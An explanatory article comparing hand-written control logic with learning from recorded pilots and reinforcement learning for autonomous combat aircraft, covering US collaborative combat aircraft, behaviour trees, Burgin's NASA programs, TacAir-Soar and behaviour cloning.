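# Autonomous fighter aircraft: learning combat behaviour from recorded pilots or writing the control logic by hand

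## How an autonomous fighter chooses its moves

An autonomous combat aircraft is a jet whose software decides how to fly and fight for at least part of a mission, without a pilot working the controls. The United States Air Force has begun to buy such jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fly uncrewed and fight alongside crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. Each needs a rule for choosing its next action from what it senses. Engineers can write that rule by hand, train software to copy recordings of human pilots, or let software learn by trial and error in a simulator. People who work on these aircraft disagree about how much to rely on each method, although few would use only one.

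### Combat within and beyond visual range

In a dogfight, or combat within visual range, opposing pilots can see each other's aircraft, usually from a few miles away or less. Each side turns to point its gun or short-range missiles at the other while staying out of the other's line of fire. Success depends on geometry and on energy, meaning speed and height, which a pilot can trade for each other. The situation changes from second to second, but both sides can see most of what they need to know.

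Beyond visual range, the opponents may be tens of miles apart and know of each other only through radar, other sensors and reports from friendly aircraft. They fight with radar-guided missiles such as the American AIM-120. A pilot has to decide when to switch on a radar that may reveal the aircraft, when to fire, how long to keep guiding the missile, and when to turn and flee from an incoming one. The flying is often gentler than in a dogfight. The hard part is deciding with partial information and then waiting, often for tens of seconds, to find out whether the decision was right.

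Much of the research concerns close-range dogfights, but the first collaborative combat aircraft seem to be heading for fights beyond visual range. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024), written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, recommended more work on scenarios beyond visual range and noted that two earlier surveys of autonomous air combat had dealt with models for winning one-on-one engagements. According to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*, the US Air Force has said repeatedly that it will tailor its first generation of uncrewed fighters to delivering air-to-air weapons, and both types have fired the AIM-120, a beyond-visual-range missile, in tests. Winning a dogfight therefore demonstrates only part of the skill these aircraft need.

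### The layers of control

An autonomous fighter's control system has layers, and the lowest keeps the aircraft in the air. Researchers often use the F-16 as an example, which its designers gave relaxed static stability to make it more manoeuvrable. A stable aircraft tends to return to its path after a gust. Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the F-16 does not, so a flight control computer has to correct it all the time. Even when a human flies it, the stick only sends the computer what Search calls a "request", and the computer works out how to move the tail and wing surfaces to meet it.

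Work of this kind belongs to control engineering, which has well-understood equations for it. A common one is the proportional–integral–derivative controller. Let e be the error, the gap between the pitch angle (say) that the pilot wants and the angle the aircraft has. The controller's correction u is then

u(t) = K₁e(t) + K₂∫e(t)dt + K₃ de(t)/dt.

The first term grows with the error. The second builds up while an error persists, which removes a lasting offset. The third depends on how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. Engineers choose the three constants K and can analyse the resulting controller on paper before anyone flies it.

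A second layer picks manoeuvres, such as turning hard left, climbing, slowing down or rolling in behind the opponent. It passes its choice down as stick and throttle movements or as a heading, height and speed to reach. Above it, a third layer picks tactics and targets. It decides which opponent to pursue, whether to attack or defend, and when a shot is worth taking.

The dispute between written and learned behaviour concerns these upper two layers. Learning has made little headway in the bottom layer. Search cites earlier work showing that software that moves the control surfaces directly is unlikely to succeed. Learned agents flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, but they controlled only the stick, rudder and throttle, and the flight computer moved the surfaces. Classical control has difficulty in the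 higher layers. Search gives the example of "Death Claw", an automatic gun run for the F-16 built on classical control, which had some effect against ground targets but was not a viable way to attack other aircraft.

Industry divides the software slightly differently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) distinguishes flight autonomy, which takes off, follows a planned path and lands, from mission autonomy, which carries out complex actions based on basic directions from a pilot in another aircraft. Mission autonomy covers roughly the upper two layers. An uncrewed jet's push-button takeoff is therefore not evidence of how it would fight.

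### State, action and policy

Researchers describe all these choices in the same notation. The state, s, is what the aircraft knows at a moment: its own speed, height and attitude, its fuel and weapons, and whatever it has learned about the opponent. The action, a, is what it does next. The policy, π, is the rule that connects them:

a = π(s).

Search's simulator, Tunnel, is a small example. A simulated F-16 has to fly about 1.5 nautical miles down a corridor only four wingspans wide. In the final version of one experiment, s was a list of 36 numbers: the distances to the nearest wall in nine directions at each of the last four time steps. The actions are movements of the stick, throttle and rudder, and the policy π turns s into those movements. Including the last four steps matters because a single set of distances doesn't show whether a wall is getting closer. A real aircraft never has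 the complete state of the world, which s often stands for in textbooks, so its policy must work from measurements and memory.

The same notation can describe a controller with layers. A tactical policy uses the state to choose a goal, g = π₃(s), such as "get behind the nearer opponent". A manoeuvring policy then uses both the state and the goal to choose the action, a = π₂(s, g). Engineers could write π₃ by hand and train π₂, or do the reverse.

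Nothing in the equation fixes what π is made of. It may be a page of if-then rules or a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. There are three ways to obtain one:

- Engineers can write it, drawing on pilots' advice, as explicit logic such as a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions.
- They can collect demonstrations, which are recordings of the situations experts met and the actions they took, and train the policy to reproduce them, most simply by behaviour cloning, which predicts the expert's action from the situation.
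- They can let the policy act in a simulator, score the results with a numerical reward, and adjust it over many attempts until the score rises, a method that goes by the name of reinforcement learning.

### Where the American programme stands

In February 2026 the Air Force confirmed that Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, was supplying the mission software for General Atomics's YFQ-42A prototype, and that Shield AI was supplying it for Anduril's YFQ-44A. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Collins's program, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours that month while an operator on the ground sent it commands. Shield AI's program, Hivemind, first flew on a YFQ-44A a few weeks later. According to the company's account in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026), the software handled updates mid-mission and showed "initial operational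 behaviors" during that flight.

Both programs comply with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned standard that every supplier of mission software must follow. It is meant to let the Air Force move software between aircraft without depending on one company. The US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the two pairings as proof that mission software can be separated from the airframe.

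The pairings are not permanent. In June the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for the aircraft and opened a separate competition for the software. The production aircraft drop the Y from their names. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) lists six firms in the software pool. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, entered the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose one primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only for software whose combat capability meets its pilots' needs. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports a later aim of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and an eventual fleet of 1,000.

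Crewed fighters flew beside both types during the summer of 2026 but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives". The software on board turned those directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The service wants this division of labour in general. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a set of US Air Force briefing slides, says that people will "battle manage" these aircraft in teams and not fly them. When a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in July, the US Air Force (2026) stressed that humans retained oversight of the weapon's release.

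A YFQ-42A made a similar shot in November. Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would "provide limited details" about the exercise afterwards (*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

### What the makers disclose about the software

The companies are fairly open about what their software is for. Shield AI has said that Hivemind can route an aircraft around no-fly zones, avoid or engage obstacles and respond to unexpected conditions. Its product page, *Hivemind Solutions*, also advertises runtime assurance, a separate monitor that overrides a policy in flight when a stated limit is about to be broken. The page describes only the monitoring, not the override. Shield AI's engineers build each version from a common kit, which the company's *From Concept to Combat* (2024) describes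 as reference architectures, libraries of autonomy code, and tools for simulation, testing and analysis. General Atomics reported that Sidekick interpreted an operator's commands and had the aircraft carry them out "with high accuracy".

An outsider cannot tell from any of this how the behaviour came about. A library of autonomy code may hold behaviour trees, trained networks or both. An aircraft that routes itself around a no-fly zone may be running a path-planning algorithm that an engineer could read, and any method could follow a command with "high accuracy". The October flight adds little because, as Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the details of the software. Even the type of aircraft does not make the software supplier obvious, since the Air Force's slides list Anduril's own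 mission software, along with Shield AI's and RTX's, among the programs that have flown on collaborative combat aircraft.

Shield AI took part in the X-62A flights and bought Heron Systems, a firm that according to Janes had applied reinforcement learning to jet aircraft, so it knows how to train a policy by trial and error. This hints that the YFQ-44A may use such a policy but does not establish it, because a company can learn from a research aircraft and still ship hand-written logic in a product. The Air Force's rules do not force suppliers to make their methods public either. As the Air Force describes it, the common architecture is meant to make software portable, and the licence fee depends on what the software achieves. A supplier could win the 2027 selection with any mixture of methods, and the public might never learn which.

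### Why so much of the evidence comes from simulated opponents

Because the makers publish so little, most of the open evidence comes from elsewhere, and much of it concerns computer-generated forces, the simulated aircraft that act as opponents or teammates in pilot training. According to Gorton and colleagues, today's simulated opponents are predictable and not very realistic, so instructors have to control many aspects of them by hand to give pilots the training they need. Building better ones the traditional way is slow. Developers interview expert pilots, turn the answers into a conceptual model, and program the model as a script, and knowledge can be lost at each step. A learned policy might shorten that work, and researchers can test one without a jet, a test range or any risk to life.

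Success with training opponents is weaker evidence about real aircraft, partly because the aim is different. A training opponent should behave like a human adversary, even a mediocre one if the lesson calls for one. Gorton and colleagues point out that uncrewed combat aircraft don't need to behave like humans. A study may show that a policy resembles recorded pilots without showing whether it would survive against them.

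Obtaining accurate information is a larger problem. A simulator can give a policy the opponent's exact position and speed. Even the X-62A, a real aircraft, received its adversary's data instead of finding the adversary with its own sensors. According to Search, a description of the adversary's state may take fewer than 100 parameters, while operational sensors could produce megabits of data every second. That data must be turned into a usable picture before any policy can act on it, and the picture will contain errors. Warning receivers report threats that are not there, radars can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and infrared sensors lose targets that stand out poorly against the sky. Without satellite navigation, an aircraft's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. VENOM, an Air Force programme that equips ordinary F-16s for autonomy tests, is meant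 to include operational sensors in those tests.

The simulator only approximates real flight dynamics, and a policy can come to depend on those approximations. Gorton and colleagues consider it an unsolved difficulty even to move a learned agent from its simulated training environment to the simulation systems that armed forces use.

These studies' findings on the labour of turning pilots' knowledge into scripts should also apply to a real aircraft's tactics, because the work is much the same. Failures are more likely to carry over than successes, because a method that fails with perfect information and idealised physics is unlikely to do better with a noisy radar.

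## The case for hand-written control logic

Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who studies automation, has doubted that dogfighting needs more than hand-coded rules. Her view appears in Knight's *AI Could Enable ‘Swarm Warfare’ for Tomorrow's Fighter Jets*, a Wired article about a Pentagon project that tested artificial intelligence in simulated F-16s. The article opens with two F-16s splitting up so that their opponent can chase only one, while the other gets behind the opponent and fires a missile. A pilot could describe that manoeuvre in a sentence or two, and an engineer could code it from that description.

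Cummings claims only that hand-written control logic is good enough, which could be true even if learned software flew better. The claim also covers only dogfights, which may not be the main work of the first collaborative combat aircraft.

With hand-written logic, an engineer can find the line of code that ordered a left turn and ask its author why it is there. Engineers can also write a squadron's doctrine directly into the code. If the aircraft behaves wrongly, they can look for the fault and change only that part. How well this works depends partly on how they organise the logic.

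### Rules, state machines and behaviour trees

The simplest hand-written control logic is a list of if-then rules, such as "if the opponent is less than 3,000 feet away and within 10 degrees of the nose, fire". A single rule is easy to read, but in a list of fifty, several may apply at once, and the engineers need a way to decide which one takes priority.

A state machine narrows the choice by keeping the aircraft in one named state at a time, such as patrolling, attacking or evading. Each state has its own instructions and a list of events that lead to another state. *Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (Burgin and Sidor, 1988) describes a Boeing simulation that divides a fight into seven such phases, from "neutral" to "disengage". For every phase, the user has to specify how the aircraft positions itself, gathers information and denies information to the enemy. The weakness is the number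 of possible transitions between states. Six states have 6 × 5 = 30, and a new state may need transitions to and from each of the others.

A behaviour tree replaces most of those links with an order of priority. Many times a second, the software starts at the top of the tree and works down. Each condition or action returns success, failure or "still running". The two main kinds of branching point are sequences and fallbacks. A sequence runs its items in order and stops at the first failure, which gives "if this is true, do that". A fallback runs its items in order and stops at the first one that doesn't fail, which gives "otherwise, try this".

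### A tree for a missile launch

Suppose that an uncrewed fighter has just fired a radar-guided missile when its warning receiver reports one coming the other way. Its tree is a fallback with four branches (the numbers are only illustrative):

1. If the present path reaches the ground within 6 seconds, or a pull-up has begun and the nose is still below the horizon, roll upright and pull up.
2. If the receiver reports an incoming missile, take the first of these that applies:
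   - 2a. If the missile is less than 5 seconds away, turn hard across its path and release decoys.
   - 2b. If the aircraft's own missile still needs guidance and the incoming one is more than 15 seconds away, keep guiding.
   - 2c. Otherwise, turn away and dive.
3. If a target is in range and the pilot has authorised a shot, fire.
4. Otherwise, fly the assigned patrol route.

The software runs through this tree 20 times a second. Most passes give the same answer as the one before, and the answer changes only at these moments:

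| Time | What the aircraft knows | What the checks find | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Incoming missile 28 s away; own missile needs 8 more seconds of guidance | 1 fails, 2a fails, 2b applies | Keep guiding |
| 8 s | Incoming missile 20 s away; own missile needs no more help | 1, 2a and 2b fail | Turn away and dive |
| 22 s | Incoming missile 8 s away; ground 5.5 s ahead | 1 applies | Roll upright and pull up |
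| 26 s | Incoming missile 4 s away; nose level | 1 fails, 2a applies | Turn hard and release decoys |
| 31 s | No missile warning; no target in range | 1, 2 and 3 fail | Fly the patrol route |

The aircraft abandons an escape dive that gets too low, without a separate rule, because the ground branch is at the top. If an engineer moved that branch below the missile branch, the aircraft would keep diving to evade the missile even if it hit the ground.

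The second half of the ground condition keeps the aircraft from alternating between diving and pulling up. Without it, the predicted impact would move beyond 6 seconds as soon as pulling up began, and the tree would return the aircraft to its dive.

An investigator could reconstruct every decision in the table from a log of the conditions, but couldn't tell from the log whether 15 seconds was a sensible threshold in 2b. With a threshold of 22 seconds, the aircraft would give up on its own missile after 6 seconds, two seconds too early. Someone has to weigh a wasted missile against a safer escape, and the tree contains only the number that person chose. The default branch has a similar limit, since it sends the aircraft back to its patrol route in any situation the designers failed to list.

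### Burgin's programs for NASA

Engineers have been writing logic of this general kind for air combat since 1969, when work began on the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic programs. NASA's Langley Research Center wanted a computer opponent to replace one of the two pilots in its combat simulator. Navy and Air Force pilots offered suggestions for the original version, which Burgin and Fogel described in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (1975). The program predicted where each of several trial manoeuvres would lead, scored the results with values its developers had chosen, and flew the manoeuvre with the highest score.

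Pilots who lost to the program often complained that it flew in ways no real aircraft could. Burgin's team responded with a version that moved simulated control surfaces and obeyed the same equations of motion as the human pilot's aircraft. Hankins (1979), in *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, evaluated one version with a very complete aerodynamic model and another with a much simpler one. Both "competed extremely well" against highly trained American pilots, so an over-generous flight model can't explain all of the program's success.

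Northrop wanted the program for its own simulator, but its minicomputer was too slow to search through trial manoeuvres in the 50 milliseconds available. Burgin's team therefore replaced the search with if-then rules.

These use two angles. Let λ be how far the opponent lies off the aircraft's nose, so that 0° is dead ahead and 180° is directly behind. Let ε describe where the opponent is going, with 0° meaning directly away and 180° straight towards the aircraft. On every pass, the program first checks whether the aircraft needs to pull out of a dive, using a table of safe dive angles for each speed and height. If it doesn't, the program makes a tactical decision every 0.5 to 1.5 seconds:

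- If λ is at most 30° and ε at most 45°, point the nose at the opponent for a shot.
- Otherwise, if λ + ε is at most 90°, fly towards the opponent's present position.
- If the sum is between 90° and 180°, aim behind the opponent, at roughly where it was three seconds earlier.
- If both angles exceed 120°, the opponent is behind and closing, so evade.
- In all remaining cases, fly towards the opponent.

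Other rules, based on physics, set how tightly the aircraft turns. Every fighter turns fastest at a particular speed, called its corner velocity. When the aircraft is above that speed, the program commands the tightest possible turn, because the extra drag slows the aircraft toward its corner velocity. Near or below that speed, the program commands only a turn that the aircraft can sustain without losing speed.

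The routine that makes these choices is about 380 lines of Fortran, comments included, and Burgin and Sidor print all of it. Anyone who reads the listing can find a mistake in it. The rule for aiming ahead of the opponent when both angles are 30° or less can never run, because the pointing rule just above it applies first in every such case. Burgin and Sidor's test fights would not have exposed this mistake, since the program never had a chance to use the pointing rule in any of them.

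Their account of other faults is good evidence that engineers can repair written logic, and that repairs take work. In a steep loop, the aircraft's nose could pass the vertical before its flight path did. The program then reversed its command, sometimes several times in a row, until the aircraft stalled. The team traced the fault to rules that mixed the direction of the nose with that of the flight path, then changed how the program calculated turns.

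A later version occasionally flew into the ground even though it began to pull up on time. At first, the engineers suspected a lag in the simulated controls, but shortening the lag didn't help. The real cause was that the program worked out its pitch command from the present direction of flight, although that direction itself rotates during a pull-up, at a rate of

ω = aₙ/V,

where aₙ is the acceleration at right angles to the flight path and V is the speed. At 200 metres a second and 5 g, ω is about 0.245 radians, or 14 degrees, a second. The program had been leaving this term out, so the aircraft always pulled up less sharply than the rules intended. Adding it corrected the pitch command. A correction still has to reach the users, however. A version distributed around 1978 had severe deficiencies, and several Navy and Air Force simulators ended up with that version or its descendants.

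How well did the rules fight? Burgin and Sidor gave them an F-4 and set it against an F-15, a better-turning aircraft, flown by the older trial-manoeuvre logic. They scored each moment with an index that runs from 0 to 100:

PI = 50(1 − λ/180) + 50(1 − ε/180),

taking λ here from the direction of flight instead of the nose. An index of at least 80 is necessary for a gun shot, although it doesn't guarantee one. In eleven simulated fights, most of them about 20 seconds long, the F-4 often stayed roughly level when its aircraft should have put it at a disadvantage. In one fight, the testers added 10,000 pounds to the F-15 to bring its ratio of thrust to weight down to the F-4's, and the F-4 got a chance to fire.

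These results are encouraging but limited. The opponent was another program by the same team, and small changes in the starting angles produced very different fights. Burgin and Sidor thought valid statistics would need well over 100 starting conditions.

A related program handled missile evasion. In Northrop's flight simulator, a rule-based version escaped two surface-to-air missiles at once at very low altitude. NASA's flight research centre had hoped to have a computer on the ground radio the program's commands to a real aircraft, but this proved too complex for the contract. Burgin and Sidor still listed a flight on a remotely piloted aircraft as the ultimate proof of their tactics.

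### TacAir-Soar

Burgin's close-combat programs mostly flew duels. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began TacAir-Soar in 1992 to cover the rest of a pilot's job as well. Its rules break a mission into goals and smaller goals, and keep choosing the next step as the situation changes. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar could carry out most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. During a 1997 exercise, it flew all the simulated US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break.

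A closer test came in July 1998, in a five-day training exercise called RoadRunner. F-16 pilots in simulators flew alongside F-16s controlled by TacAir-Soar, attacking air defences and airfields. As Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, the program's aircraft shot down more enemies than the trainees did in the first two days. By the third day, the two groups were about equal.

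Nielsen worked for Soar Technology, the company bringing TacAir-Soar into military use, and the kill count doesn't show who had more chances to shoot. The early lead was also a bad sign for the mission, because TacAir-Soar's aircraft were scoring against enemy fighters that kept getting through, and were too busy with them to bomb their targets. Once the trainees improved, TacAir-Soar's aircraft almost always reached their targets.

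The exercise also tested whether people could follow the program's reasoning. The developers had linked its rules to the doctrine, documents and pilot interviews behind them, and an observer could inspect a decision as the program made it. The documented reasons for the rules were evidently not enough for someone trying to understand a fight as it happened. Experts who watched still wanted a better picture of each aircraft's assessment of the fight, so the developers built a display that showed it next to the resulting decision.

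A demonstration later that year showed doctrine written directly into code. A human pilot led a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice, through speech-to-text software. His commands were imprecise, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it held its course and asked him to authenticate himself. The theatre's rules required pilots to check unknown directives with a code, so the wingman was following procedure. It was little help to its leader at that moment, but anyone who knew the procedure could see why it had not turned.

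TacAir-Soar's mistakes included jerky corrections in flight, which the developers noticed only when people in high-quality simulators flew close to it. But one pilot who had lost his leader joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance before a controller stepped in.

### Two engineered functions on the F-16

Those results all come from simulators. Engineered logic has also flown on real fighters, mostly in narrower jobs.

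The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is the best-known example. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot does not act in time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then hands back control. The manoeuvre is essentially the one at the top of Burgin's rules. Even this takes a good deal of engineering, and Search cites earlier work on how the control systems become more complex as engineers work up to this function.

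The system's task suits hand-written logic because success is easy to define: the aircraft must clear the ground. The system can't choose a target, assess whether an attack is worth the risk or outmanoeuvre an opponent. It also can't determine whether pulling up will carry the aircraft into an enemy's line of fire.

Death Claw, the automatic gun run, was meant to do more of the fighting. It had some effect on ground targets but was not viable against other aircraft. Search doesn't explain the difference, but the geometry suggests a reason. The gun points along the aircraft's axis, so the controller has to aim the whole aircraft at the place where the target will be when the shells arrive. For a building, that is where it already is. But if a fighter starts a 5 g turn as the shells leave the gun, and they take one second to reach it, it will be about ½ × 161 × 1² ≈ 80 feet from where a straight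 path would have taken it, more than twice the wingspan of an F-16. A controller that corrects the present error can't foresee the turn, so it needs another rule to predict what the opponent will do, and writing that rule is a tactical problem.

Neither function settles Cummings's argument. Ground collision avoidance shows that engineers can trust hand-written logic with an aircraft's controls in an emergency. Death Claw is a failure of one simple controller, and a more detailed set of rules might have worked better.

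### Turning pilots' knowledge into rules

The most practical objection to hand-written logic is the labour. Gorton and colleagues complain that turning interviews into scripts is slow, and the complaint is an old one. After almost twenty years of work, Burgin and Sidor called improving their program's tactics "very time-consuming and tedious". For each change, they had to rewrite the logic and then test it against skilled pilots, since they had found that runs between computers were not enough.

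One reply is to let pilots write the rules themselves, without a programmer in between. Navy pilots with current experience in F-14s and F-18s built the rule base for a 1987 version of Burgin's program. Burgin and Sidor wondered whether they could put all the rules in plain English, so that a fighter pilot could change them at will and see what happened. More recent tools use diagrams. Stottler Henke's *Building Adaptive Opponents for Pilot Training* describes the company's own software, in which developers draw an opponent's behaviour as a network of states and transitions. A drawing tool can speed up only the programming, and someone still has to work out what the pilot knows.

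Better tools don't help much when pilots can't say what they do. Training manuals describe standard moves such as the high-speed yo-yo, and several simulation programs have built their tactics from these moves. But Burgin and Sidor say pilots rarely complete them in a real dogfight, because the opponent keeps changing the situation. Code based on the manual therefore captures only part of what pilots do in the air. The user also has to decide, partly by guessing, when each move should begin. If the user gets it wrong, the simulated aircraft may start a climb without the speed to finish it.

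Defenders of hand-written logic can argue that software doesn't have to reproduce a pilot's skill in the pilot's own way. Burgin's program was good at getting behind an opponent but poor at the last few degrees of aiming, the sort of thing a pilot does by feel. The team adapted a control system that other engineers had proposed for surface-to-air missiles, rather than trying to extract that feel from pilots. It worked well, although it needed new settings for each type of aircraft. This argument is convincing for aiming, where the goal is a measurable angle, but less so for a judgement such as when to abandon an attack, because there is no existing equation to adapt.

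### Opponents that pilots learn to read

Pilots in flight simulators generally accepted the if-then program's manoeuvres as realistic, but after a few sessions they could anticipate what it would do next. Burgin and Sidor responded to this criticism by adding three moves from the training manuals. When both a new move and the ordinary rules were available, the program used a random number to choose between them.

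The added variety did not always make the program fight better. One move turned the F-4 away from an approaching F-15 to try to meet it nose to nose, but the F-15 reversed its turn and got into a firing position. In another, the F-4 dived to make its attacker overshoot, but it lost 5,700 feet and gained less than the team had expected against an opponent flying straight and level. The third, a steep pull-up, broke a stalemate in the F-4's favour. Randomness makes a program harder to predict, but each alternative has to be nearly as good as the usual move, or the opponent gains whenever the program picks it.

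Stottler Henke's opponents deal with the same problem by relying only partly on hand-written logic. People draw the behaviours, but a reinforcement learning method called dynamic scripting adapts how the opponent uses them as it gains experience.

Predictability is a more serious fault in a training opponent than in a combat aircraft, because a trainee can fight the same program every day for a week. An enemy would fight it less often, although a fleet of several hundred jets running the same software would give the enemy many chances to study it. Predictability is partly an advantage for the pilot directing such a jet, because a flight leader needs to know what a wingman will do after an order. In the 1998 demonstration, new pilots could lead TacAir-Soar's aircraft into simulated combat after five minutes' training in its vocabulary.

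## The case for learning from recorded pilot missions

Pilots can demonstrate skills they can't explain. Imitation learning, meaning any method that trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, makes use of this. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) describe real-time control skills as "ordinarily tacit", meaning that the people who have them can't put them into words. Their solution was to record what a trained expert does in many situations and have a program work out rules that link the situations to the expert's actions. An engineer using this method doesn't need to ask a pilot when to begin a climbing turn, because the recordings show when the pilot began one.

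Recordings also spare engineers from designing the reward that reinforcement learning needs. A reward for shooting down an opponent is easy to write, but a reward for being a good wingman would have to put numbers on spacing, fuel, caution with the radar and when to leave a fight. Gorton and colleagues point out that some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to express as a reward. They add that experts may have firm views on how an aircraft should do a task, since realistic behaviour can mean following doctrine and set procedures. Even *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relies on trial and error, considers supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, preferable when flight data exist.

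Few supporters want imitation alone. Search, a US Air Force test pilot for remotely piloted aircraft, calls reinforcement learning reliable and powerful for air-to-air engagements. He expects engineers will need ways to simplify the problem as autonomous jets take on real sensors and more kinds of mission, and thinks good recordings from fighter training could make imitation a more practical choice. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, is mainly interested in creating better opponents for pilots to train against. In *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training*, Strand, Gorton and Bråthen (2025) present imitation as one of three alternatives to building behaviour by hand, alongside reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, which breed better policies from a population of candidates. Imitation has been studied much less than reinforcement learning.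 Of the 24 groups of studies in FFI's 2024 survey, two used imitation learning and 19 used reinforcement learning.

### Flying as a teammate expects

A flight leader's need for a predictable wingman is also an argument for imitation. Search argues that training software to replicate human behaviour can make it easier to interpret. That can only be true of the software's behaviour, because a network trained on recordings is the same kind of mass of numbers as one trained by trial and error. A flight leader who sees a wingman break off an attack can ask what a pilot in that position would be thinking, and the answer should often help explain a policy trained on pilots from the same air force. With hand-written logic, the leader has to learn the rules first. A policy that discovered its own tactics in a simulator may do things that no pilot's experience helps to explain.

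Xue, Ma and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai make a similar argument in *Development of a Human Piloted Air Combat Engagement Database*. They expect that, in the short term, autonomous air combat will depend on people and machines working together. They conclude that the aircraft's tactical decisions and control movements must correspond to a human's, and that researchers therefore need to collect and study what human pilots do.

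According to Gorton and colleagues, Källström and two co-authors asked 25 pilots which characteristics of simulated aircraft mattered in training. The pilots considered deterministic behaviour essential for basic training and wanted behaviour that followed doctrine for full missions. These answers don't favour imitation over hand-written logic, which can also be deterministic and follow doctrine. For example, TacAir-Soar's wingman did both when it requested an authentication code from its leader.

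It is plausible that pilots would find a cloned wingman easier to predict than a hand-written one, but none of the cloning experiments described here tested this directly by having pilots fly with both and predict each one's next move. Copying people also has drawbacks. An uncrewed jet can make turns that would cause a pilot to black out, and a policy that copies people will leave some of that freedom unused. Enemy pilots also know how people fly, so they may be able to predict the jet's moves too.

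### From a recording to a policy

Behaviour cloning turns flying into a problem of predicting what an expert pilot did in a given situation. While the expert flies, the simulator or aircraft logs the state s and the pilot's action a many times a second, producing a long sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the next step, in which a program splits all the flights into separate pairs (s, a) and pools them. Each pair is then a training example, with the state as the input and the pilot's action as the answer to predict.

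The pairs usually need preparation. Engineers rescale the numbers to similar ranges, because height runs to tens of thousands of feet while a stick position may run from −1 to 1. They also often replace the single state with a short window of recent states, as Search did in Tunnel.

Training then looks for the policy whose answers come closest to the pilot's. With N pairs, and θ standing for all the adjustable numbers in the network, a common measure of the gap is the mean squared error:

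J(θ) = (1/N) Σ (π(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ)².

Suppose the pilot held the stick at 0.6 of its travel. A prediction of 0.5 adds 0.01 to the sum and a prediction of 0.2 adds 0.16, so an error four times as large adds sixteen times as much. The program draws a small batch of pairs, calculates the loss, shifts θ slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

When experts disagree, minimising squared error can teach a policy to do something none of them did. Suppose two pilots meet the same head-on threat, and one breaks fully left (−1) while the other breaks fully right (+1). The total squared error for a prediction x is (x + 1)² + (x − 1)² = 2x² + 2, which is lowest at x = 0, so the best-scoring policy flies straight ahead. To avoid this, engineers can train on one pilot at a time, or have the network give a probability for each of several distinct actions and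 then pick one.

Finally, the engineers fix the parameters θ and put the network in the pilot's place. The network takes the state as input and outputs an action, the simulator moves the aircraft, and the new state goes back into the network. Each action now affects the next input, which predictions did not do during training. A small mistake can therefore take the aircraft into a state slightly unlike those in the recordings, where the next mistake may be larger.

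A low loss on recordings is therefore poor evidence that a clone can fly. *Aero-VPA* (2026) studied agile flight guided by images, though not in fighters. On 5,000 recorded frames held out from training, the main clone's velocity commands had a median error of 0.02 metres a second, yet the clones failed all 60 missions they flew. An expert's command barely changes from one moment to the next, so the network had learned to repeat the previous command, which it received as an input. Replacing that input with one from another moment changed the output by 0.85 metres a second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The network's commands therefore depended very little on where it was or where it was supposed to go. Withholding the previous command didn't help, because a second clone copied the measured velocity instead.

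### Inferring what the pilot wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the pilot's goals from the recordings and leaves the choice of actions until later. In the form that Gorton and colleagues describe, the researcher lists features φ that might matter to a pilot and assumes that the pilot's hidden reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The method searches for reward weights under which the pilots' recorded choices make sense. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the weighted reward.

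A made-up example shows how choices reveal weights. Let each second behind the opponent earn 1 point, and each second within range of another enemy's missiles cost c points. In one recording, the pilot spent 20 seconds behind the opponent and 5 seconds exposed, then broke off. Staying would have brought the totals to 30 and 15. Breaking off was the better choice only if

20 − 5c ≥ 30 − 15c, so c ≥ 1.

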